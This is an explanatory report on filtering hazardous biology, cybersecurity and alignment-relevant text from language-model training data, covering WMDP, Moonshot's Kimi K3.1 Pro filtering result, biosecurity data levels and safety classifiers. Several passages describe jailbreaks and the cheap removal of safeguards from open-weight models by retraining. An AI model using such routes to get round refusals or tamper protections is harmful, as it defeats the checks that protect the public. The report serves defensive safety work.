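# Filtering hazardous and alignment-relevant training data without curation experts

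## What filtering training data involves

Training data filtering means removing selected text from the material a language model learns from. Developers routinely filter for quality, discarding duplicates, spam and garbled pages. Filtering for safety uses much the same tools to remove documents that would teach the model something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, or encourage it to behave badly. A large company can assign biologists, policy writers and data engineers to this work. The question is whether a small team without these specialists can do it too, using safety classifiers (models that score a text for a category of harm) released by others and general language models that label documents according to a written policy.

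### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as a series of stages, which different developers sometimes carry out. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and gains most of its general knowledge. Many developers then add annealing (or midtraining), a shorter stage that uses higher-quality and more specialized text. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to teach the model a task or a manner of answering. Finally, the developer either publishes the model's parameters (its "weights", the numbers that training adjusts) or keeps them on its own servers and lets people use the model remotely. A model whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain is called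 an open-weight model.

A developer worried about dangerous knowledge could leave the corpus alone and instead fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests. This is much cheaper than filtering, but the knowledge stays in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back. Users also find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around refusals without any retraining.

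A company that runs the model on its own servers can also screen inputs and outputs and ban accounts. It loses these defenses once it publishes the weights, and it cannot recall the copies. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, reports in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found stripping the safeguards from capable open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost". O'Brien and colleagues report that existing protections against such tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer. Developers still have reasons to publish weights. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper and easier to adapt, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a July 2026 letter asking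 policymakers not to prohibit them.

Removing hazardous text before pretraining is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous information, rather than to make it refuse requests for that information. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the public work on filtering, explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model without bomb-making knowledge is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and computing power than disabling the model's refusals.

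Filtering gives only partial protection. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open weights but does not call it durable. In the underlying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning for about 80 US dollars. Those models do not read text, so the price may not carry over to language models, but the same method of attack applies. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use a dangerous passage that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool fetches, which no training data filter can prevent.

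### The filter as a procedure

Most safety filtering follows the same steps. The team defines a category of unwanted text in enough detail that two people would sort the same documents the same way. It obtains examples from inside and outside the category and uses them to train a classifier or check an existing one. It then scores every document in the corpus with the classifier, picks a threshold, and removes the documents that score above it. Finally, it trains the model on the remaining documents and tests it.

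Nearly every step can vary. Scoring hundreds of millions of documents with a classifier takes a lot of compute, so a team may first use a blocklist, a list of words whose presence flags a document, and send only the flagged documents to the classifier. Filtering can also remove parts of a document instead of the whole. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or fragments of words). For the same reduction in unwanted abilities, this reduced harmless abilities less than removing whole documents did.

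The final test checks whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge and whether filtering damaged its other abilities. If a filtered model does badly on virology questions, the filter may be responsible, or the model may simply be too small to answer them well. Only comparison with a second model, trained in the same way on the unfiltered corpus, can show which, and a team that can barely pay for one training run will not have a second model.

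A filter can make two kinds of error at its threshold. A false negative is an unwanted document that the filter keeps, and a false positive is a harmless document that it removes. Suppose a corpus has a million documents and 1,000 are unwanted, so the base rate, the unwanted category's share of the corpus, is 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the unwanted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be respectable performance.

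| | Unwanted | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Kept | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of documents that should be removed that the filter actually removes, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed documents that should have been removed, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. More than nine in ten of the removed documents were harmless, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents, because harmless documents are so much more numerous. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a filter that removed nothing would classify 99.9% of the documents correctly, more than this filter does.

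The base rate matters especially to a team that borrows its classifier. If the same classifier filters a million documents from a specialized collection in which one document in ten is unwanted, it removes 90,000 unwanted documents and 9,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 91%. The precision that a classifier's maker measured on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to its precision on ordinary web text.

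Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Whether it is better to remove too much or too little depends on how valuable the harmless documents are. EleutherAI, whose biology filter discarded nearly a tenth of the training documents with little effect on general ability, came to see under-filtering as the more common concern. That judgment suits a corpus with plenty of text to spare, but it is less obviously right for a team building a biology assistant, because the harmless documents a biology filter removes will mostly be about biology.

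### Knowledge and propensity

Safety filters can target a model's knowledge or its propensities. Filtering for knowledge limits what a model knows or can do by removing text such as the steps of a laboratory protocol or a way around the screening of DNA orders. Filtering for propensity removes text that might affect what a model tends to do, even if the text contains no dangerous information. Examples include abusive language, which a model might imitate, and stories in which an AI turns on its makers, which might suggest to a model how an AI is supposed to act.

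Whether the team is filtering for knowledge or propensity changes what it has to look for. For knowledge, content matters and attitude hardly does, because an article that condemns a weapon while describing how to build it still teaches the method. Attitude may matter most for propensity, since a news report about abuse differs from abuse itself. The chances of success also differ. EleutherAI remarks that filtering seems to work for hazardous biology but not for toxicity. One plausible reason is that a specialized fact appears in relatively few places, whereas a model can piece together an insult from ordinary words.

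Tests also need to distinguish whether a model complies with dangerous requests from whether it has dangerous knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tests for open-weight models, measures the two separately. Its knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions and takes whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model's most likely reply would have been a refusal, so a tendency to refuse isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

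### WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge

Those multiple-choice questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, the public benchmark that researchers commonly use to check whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

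The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. A public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbor or a component of the dangerous kind. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. One question, for example, is about which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher would need to know. To test the proxy, they held back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after treatment to make them forget the subject. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark tracks knowledge more hazardous than what it tests directly, though it comes from only two models.

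WMDP scores are weaker evidence about danger, as Li and colleagues make clear. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, far above chance. They therefore also tested on 868 questions that other language models had failed to guess from the answer choices alone. Because of such shortcuts, small differences on the full benchmark deserve some suspicion.

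The gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work is larger still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet; the others also had the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that language models likely multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In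 Silico Biology Tasks* found that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The laboratory trial also used models that are now well over a year old. It does not show that current models are harmless, but it is a good reason not to read a WMDP score as a probability of attack. The benchmark is better suited to judging a filter, where the aim is to establish that knowledge is missing.

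### Three situations a small team may be in

A team that pretrains a model from scratch controls all of its training data, but few small teams can do this at a large scale. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Even a newcomer's first open-weight model, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), took 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 specialized chips. A small team can realistically pretrain only a much smaller model, or one for a narrow purpose.

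More often, a team continues pretraining an existing open-weight model on its own text, such as legal documents or writing in an underrepresented language. It can then filter only the text it adds. A team that just fine-tunes has even less influence, because its dataset may contain a few thousand examples, compared with the trillions of words used in pretraining.

Both inherit whatever the earlier developer left in the model, which is a lot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four open-weight models on WMDP-Bio and recorded scores from 78.1% to 86.4%. A careful filter on the new data can avoid adding to this knowledge and keep out text that would shift the model's behavior, but it cannot remove what is already there. Nor can the team easily find out what an earlier filter removed. When O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers who had mentioned filtering their pretraining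 data for harmful content, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged success. "Unlearning" methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues proposed one together with their benchmark, but they concede that it does not stop someone with the weights from retraining the model on that knowledge. The choice of starting model may therefore matter more than anything the team does to its own data.

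### What curation expertise consists of

Filtering requires several kinds of expertise that one person seldom has. The most obvious is subject knowledge, such as knowing which parts of virology would help someone build a weapon and which are standard undergraduate material. This knowledge is expensive. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of that expense by training their biology classifier partly on papers the WMDP team had already sorted, which is possible only if an earlier group has done the sorting and released it.

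Writing labeling rules takes a different skill from recognizing dangerous material. A virologist may be able to identify a dangerous paper but not write instructions that let someone else do the same. The rules have to cover borderline cases, such as a history of a weapons program, a thriller with an accurate laboratory scene, or a safety manual that lists chemicals that must never be mixed. Li and colleagues faced a case of this kind when they chose to test mainly offensive knowledge, reasoning that erasing protective knowledge such as biosafety protocols would hurt legitimate users.

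Measuring errors also takes skill, and this is easy to overlook because a filter runs without it. Teams usually check their classifier against a gold set, a collection of documents labeled by people competent to judge them. They can estimate precision fairly easily by reading a sample of what the filter removed, but recall is much harder to estimate. In the invented corpus above, roughly one in 9,900 kept documents is a miss, so a reviewer reading them at random would have to read about 99,000 to find ten. An experienced curator would sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold, and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

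Ready-made tools replace some of these skills better than others. A released safety classifier incorporates its maker's subject knowledge and labeling rules, but these were fitted to the maker's purpose. A general language model used as a labeler has broad knowledge of most subjects and can apply a new policy, but someone has to write the policy and decide the awkward cases. Neither tool comes with an estimate of its errors on the team's own corpus, so the team still has to produce one.

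## Deciding what to exclude

A team must decide which documents to filter out before it can label examples or count errors. O'Brien and colleagues first defined their target, which they called biothreat proxy knowledge, and then built classifiers to find it.

A phrase such as "dangerous biology" is too vague to be a labeling rule, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels would learn a mix of the labelers' opinions. Most of the judgment in filtering goes into writing the instructions for hard cases.

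### A vaccine paper as a test case

Suppose the corpus contains a paper on a new vaccine for a respiratory virus. To test whether the vaccine slows transmission, the researchers housed vaccinated and unvaccinated animals together and recorded how often the virus passed between them. Their introduction reviews how the virus moves from host to host. The work is meant to protect people, but its material on transmissibility would also interest someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

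The simplest rule excludes documents by topic. If the team removes everything about viruses that infect people, that includes the vaccine paper. Anyone who can follow the paper's abstract can apply this rule. A rule based on actionable detail is narrower, removing text only if it would help someone do something harmful. Under that rule, the paper's abstract and conclusions would probably stay, but its methods section might not. Applying it requires knowing which details matter. A layperson may be alarmed by a routine description of animal housing and overlook a table of measurements that would worry a virologist.

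Judging each document by its own contents also has a weakness, because a model learns from all of them together. A paper that is harmless alone might still contribute to an ability that emerges from hundreds of similar papers. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) discusses this problem for models trained on biological data. Developers cannot identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't predict, say, increased virulence but can still predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Their main option is to exclude large swaths of data. This conclusion may not fully apply to language models, which learn from prose as well as measurements, but it is a reason to doubt that removing a few bad papers would make a corpus safe.

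If a textbook in the same corpus explains what the vaccine paper explains, removing only the paper achieves very little, so the rule has to cover both. When material is also freely available on the web, the case for removing it is stronger if it is scattered across many specialized papers than if it is a single well-known fact that an attacker can look up. A model could find the relevant parts of those papers, connect them and explain them to someone who could not have done so alone.

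Finally, the team has to consider who might need the paper. The team can follow the approach of *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and safety classifiers whose annotators considered both the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. One annotator wanted to keep a sentence of practical health advice because people with the condition would lose information they needed. The harm of removing the vaccine paper depends almost entirely on the model's purpose, since the paper might be useful in an assistant for hospital doctors but never in a legal assistant.

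The two teams could therefore write quite different rules:

- **Legal assistant:** Remove any document mainly about the biology of viruses that infect people or animals, whatever the author's purpose. When in doubt, remove it.
- **Hospital assistant:** Keep research on vaccines and treatments unless it contains methods or measurements that would help someone change how a virus spreads. Send doubtful cases to a virologist.

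The first team removes the vaccine paper without needing an expert. The second team may well keep it, but only a specialist can confirm that it belongs in the training data.

### Context, language and culture

Unlike the vaccine paper, many texts take on a different significance in different settings. Bengio and colleagues point out that whether data is harmful depends on context, and that the internet's many languages and cultural biases in content moderation make large datasets harder to filter. They also list expense, classification errors, and damage to the quality of the remaining dataset as obstacles.

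*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* includes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that annotators marked as an invitation to substance abuse. The pretraining filters let it through, two safety classifiers labelled it unsafe, and a third labelled it controversial. Selling such sweets is legal in some places and a crime in others, so a rule against "promoting illegal drugs" has no single correct answer for this text unless it names a jurisdiction. Political content raises a similar problem, and one annotator objected to the removal of another sentence as a "loss of some political points of view".

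A team can settle some of this in the rule itself by stating whose law applies and how to treat quotation, fiction, satire and news reporting. It also needs to test the rule in each language common in the corpus, with someone who reads that language. Translating English keywords is a poor substitute because a word may have a specialized meaning in one language and an everyday one in another. Ready-made classifiers can add further biases, such as disproportionately removing text in some dialects or on minority topics.

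### How separable the unwanted material is

Domains differ in how separable they are, meaning how easily a team can remove the unwanted documents from a corpus without losing many useful ones. Separability depends partly on whether the unwanted documents look different from the rest, and partly on whether the model could still learn the ability they teach from the documents that remain.

Hazardous biology is fairly easy to separate from other subjects. It has a specialized vocabulary, and O'Brien and colleagues could pass about 92% of their pretraining documents without further checks because each contained at most two words from their blocklist. Much of the knowledge also comes from laboratory experiments, and a model that has never read the results would often struggle to work them out. Separating hazardous from harmless material within biology is harder because vaccine research and weapons-relevant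 research share vocabulary, methods and authors.

In cybersecurity, hazardous knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge. Attackers can learn where to look from the same public notices that administrators use to decide what to repair. To exploit a software flaw, an attacker has to read code, work out what it does in unusual conditions, and write more code, and programmers do the same to fix bugs. Removing every text that teaches these skills would take away much of the programming ability that people use language models for.

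Behaviors may be even harder to filter out. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors, and EleutherAI's contrast between biology and toxicity fits this pattern. Manipulation, for example, appears in novels, news reports and office emails. Whether removing writing about AI misalignment helps at all is a separate question.

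### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided a rare measurement of how filtering affects a model's hacking ability. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3, with far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew steadily with this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recounts that Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in its general midtraining data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises.

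Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing despite the usual protections. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier K3 solved 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

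Without filtering, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That is a real effect, but the filtered model still succeeds at about four in five tasks.

The effect may have been so small because Moonshot missed some of the relevant text, because K3.1 Pro retained what K3 had already learned about security in pretraining, or because the ability depends mainly on general programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but the last one fits the test well because the flaws were recent and the model had the source code, so skill mattered more than remembered facts. WMDP-Bio mostly tests remembered facts, so its scores are hard to compare with this result, and part of the apparent contrast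 between biology and cybersecurity may come from the difference between the tests.

Moonshot set its standard relative to existing models. The Indian Express quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Maier's account, Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The vaccine example tested whether a document was already available elsewhere, and Moonshot applied the same test to a whole ability. The comparison with closed models is weak because their developers keep defenses that Moonshot gives up. The permitted level also rises every time a stronger closed model appears. Moonshot has a better argument in DeepSeek's score, which shows that an open model with more of this ability already existed. K3.1 Pro would have overtaken that model without the removal.

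A small team that removes security text but keeps general code can expect only a modest reduction in hazardous capability. A rule might still distinguish attack tools from knowledge that defenders also use. China's draft export controls, described in the same Indian Express article, make a similar distinction. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. However, finding a flaw is often the first step in exploiting it, so someone who knows the field would need to draw the boundary.

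### Exclusions in biological models

Developers of models that read genetic or protein sequences can sort their data more easily, because sequence databases normally record which organism each sequence came from. They can exclude whole groups of organisms without judging entries one by one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two such choices. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left out viral proteins, and its performance on virus-related benchmarks fell noticeably. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

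These rules are coarse. The Evo 2 exclusion covers viruses of plants as well as people, including viruses that medical researchers adapt to carry genes or vaccines. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, describes the exclusions as leaving the models' desirable abilities intact. That may be true for most users but not for a researcher designing a viral vector for gene therapy. The exclusion's effect also did not last. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing kind of sequence, it became better at predicting human viruses, including which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

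### Grading biological data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a finer scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels. It grades data by the abilities an AI model could be expected to gain from them and sets stricter access conditions at each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below; the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
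| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Traits that make variants from potentially pandemic families more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance |

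According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to govern a narrow band of biological data much as hospitals handle health records, while keeping most data open. The restricted share would be an estimated 1%, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The proposal grew out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, as Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss in an interview for Lawfare.

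In the vaccine paper, genome sequences might belong at level 1 and transmission rates linked to particular variants at level 3. A filter that acts on whole documents would have to treat the paper according to its highest grade or split it up. The scheme is also meant to be applied to new datasets before AI developers can obtain them, so it would not cover papers already in a web corpus. A team filtering text can borrow the scheme's categories but would have to write its own rules for prose.

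Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules, so that individual developers do not assign the grades alone. The board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, ideally with a simple tool from the board. Committees familiar with the rules would review these classifications by a guaranteed deadline, and the board itself would examine the more worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

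Much of this design responds to past trouble with vague rules. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that US policy has told non-experts to apply uncertain standards, for example by asking whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet they define each of levels 1 to 4 as data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. They acknowledge that the definitions are a first attempt and that the board would have to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until someone specifies these, a small team without experts that adopts the levels will also be applying an uncertain standard.

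The levels also rest on two uncertain scientific assumptions, that a model gains abilities closely related to the data it sees and that measurements of what a virus does matter more than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and reproduce. If models can generalize that far from limited data, the levels would need revision, because models would be learning the more dangerous abilities from data graded as fairly safe.

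### Removing too much or too little

The case for removing too much is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it but can train a later version on useful material that was left out. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where a developer cares mainly about what users can get from the model rather than what the model has learned. They still consider filtering the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. They also found that a developer could restore dual-use material later at reasonable cost, but that doing so would be expensive for an adversary.

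The two halves of that last claim are in some tension, since the developer and the adversary would both restore the knowledge by further training, so the developer's advantage has to come from better data or more computing power. This is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most hazardous new datasets at their source. If attackers cannot obtain the data for retraining, releasing a filtered model becomes less worrying.

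Some of the harm from removing too much data falls on medicine. A model trained without virology is less useful to people who make vaccines, and the loss could matter most in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the Biosecurity Data Levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. An authority can do that for a database in a day, but to make up for data excluded from a trained model, someone would have to assemble the missing text and train the model again, or supply the relevant papers in the prompt.

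Software defenders have a similar complaint. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations check their own programs, including old ones that rarely get a security review. Large companies can pay for specialists or for restricted access to a closed model, so organizations that can afford neither would lose the most.

There is also a political objection to filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that the same techniques let whoever controls the training data suppress information they dislike. Someone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. This is a good reason for a team to publish the categories it excludes and its reasons, so that others can challenge them, though it doesn't settle how much virology to remove. The team should withhold any detailed list of the most dangerous passages,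 which attackers could use as a guide.

Removing more data than necessary is easiest to defend when the excluded field is narrow, the model's users don't need it, and the developer intends to release the weights. It is much harder to defend for a medical assistant, and harder still for a coding model, because removing enough data to eliminate most hacking ability would probably ruin the product.

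### What a team can decide without specialists

A non-expert team can safely exclude a whole subject that its users don't need. The legal assistant's developers don't have to know which virology papers are dangerous if they remove all virology. They can also drop an entire source, such as a collection of microbiology papers, or exclude records by a label that someone competent has already attached. If they exclude too much, they lose useful text but add no hazard. Some virology may still appear under other headings, so they have to check for it.

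The team is also the right judge of what its product is for, how much useful text it can accept losing, and whether to keep doubtful documents. For an open-weight model with no biomedical purpose, removing them is a sensible default. The team should write down its answers before seeing any classifier scores, because it is tempting to redefine "harmful" as whatever the classifier catches.

A team needs specialists when it wants to keep part of a hazardous field. For example, removing certain methods from vaccine research while keeping the rest requires knowing what those methods make possible. The team also needs specialists to judge whether many harmless-looking papers together provide a dangerous ability, or whether information is so widely available that removing it would achieve nothing. In cybersecurity, the team needs expert advice even for a broad exclusion, because a layperson cannot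 easily tell which security texts a coding model needs to write safe programs.

A team can reduce the number of such decisions by writing its rule first and trying it on a few dozen varied documents. Two people should sort the documents separately and compare their answers. They can fix any unclear wording that led them to disagree, but they need a specialist if they disagree about what a passage would enable someone to do. Two non-experts who keep discussing that question could easily agree on the wrong answer.

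## Ready-made safety classifiers on training documents

The cheapest way to apply an exclusion rule to millions of documents is to use a safety classifier that someone else has already trained. However, companies built most of these classifiers to check chatbot conversations, which are a different kind of text from web pages.

Most published scores for these classifiers are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. A perfect classifier scores 100.

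### Chat guard models

A chat guard is a language model trained to check the messages going into and out of a chatbot. The main downloadable families are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how one such family of classifiers was built. The training set has 1.19 million examples, 41% of them user prompts and 59% chatbot replies. Qwen Team used language models to write many of the prompts from seed examples and keywords for each category, and had several Qwen models vote on the labels. About half of the examples are in Chinese or English. Qwen Team used machine translation to extend the set to 15 more languages, and lists 119 languages and dialects as supported.

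The categories cover violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright, plus attempted jailbreaks in prompts. The classifier labels each text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial texts count as unsafe in "strict" mode and as safe in "loose" mode.

Qwen Team also tested the rival guards. The table gives average F1 scores, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

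| Model | English prompts | English replies | Replies in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 | 67.5 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 70.4 | 62.2 | 46.8 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 88.1 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 90.0 | 83.9 | 77.6 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard beats every Llama Guard and ShieldGemma model here, which helps a team with little computing power. But the comparison is biased toward Qwen3Guard, because Qwen Team averaged its own models' scores using the better mode on each benchmark. A team with unlabeled documents cannot know in advance which mode will do better.

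Scores for the same guard can also vary a lot between testers. On a public set of short texts that OpenAI released in 2022, Qwen Team reports an F1 of 79.5 for Llama Guard 3. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports 66 on the same set, or 70 after adding category descriptions and examples to the guard's instructions.

Granite Guardian is more flexible. According to IBM, it judges whether a prompt or reply meets a criterion, which can be built in or written by the user. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a leaderboard created by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Those models were versions 3.0 to 3.2, and IBM now offers guardian models in its Granite 4.1 series. A GuardBench rank does not measure how many useful documents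 a team would lose by filtering with the model.

### Classifiers that read the team's own policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text violates it, so it suits a team whose rule doesn't fit the categories of existing classifiers. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for work where good, explainable labels matter more than speed. A small team filtering a corpus often meets all three conditions.

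OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes. The download page for the larger one, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, states that it fits on a single H100, a data-center chip, and lists offline labeling among its uses. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, explains how to write a policy for the model and how long to make it. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of finished policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. They cover products for teenagers rather than training data, but a team could copy their format.

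OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores of 82.9 on the 2022 set and just under 80 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot queries. On a harder internal test, the model received several policies at once and had to apply all of them correctly to each text. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, both slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. Small errors accumulate across policies, so these figures understate accuracy on any single policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. A team with one category to exclude can avoid this problem by supplying only one policy.

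OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run at scale. OpenAI itself uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model checks. It added no biology or cybersecurity data when training gpt-oss-safeguard, so any knowledge of those subjects comes from the underlying gpt-oss model. General language models can also classify documents from a prompt, but they have their own problems.

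### Moderation services

A team can also send text to a moderation service, which runs a classifier on the provider's computers. Mendu and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API on 491 web pages that two experienced reviewers had labeled. They cut each page into 500-character pieces and gave the page the score of its highest-scoring piece. Precision was 80%, but recall was 51%, so the service missed about half of the toxic pages. They attribute the misses to Perspective's training, which concentrated on hate, sexual content and bias, while their pages also covered misinformation, crime and self-harm.

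Mendu and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but they chose the best threshold for Perspective on separate data. The owner of a service like Perspective can also change or withdraw it partway through a filtering run.

### Classifiers made for web text

Some researchers have trained classifiers on web pages specifically to filter pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues released the SafeLM classifier, named after the language model they trained with it. Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer.

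| | SafeLM classifier | HarmFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 434 million parameters | 149 million parameters |
| Training text | 30,000 web pages and 9,000 toxic posts, comments and sentences | About 253,000 web pages |
| Labels for web pages | From GPT-4o-mini | From GPT-4o |
| Output | Severity from 0 to 5 | Safe, topical or toxic, for each of five harms |
| Text read at once | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
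| Language | English | English |
| Recall | 89% at score 1 or above; 66% at 3 or above | 81% of toxic pages |

The SafeLM scale puts very different kinds of content on one scale. Mild profanity scores 1, and a brief mention of weapons or non-graphic sexual content scores 3. Hate speech and instructions for illegal acts both score 5. HarmFormer separates pages that promote a harm ("toxic") from pages that discuss it neutrally ("topical"), so a filter can remove pages encouraging self-harm and keep pages on suicide prevention.

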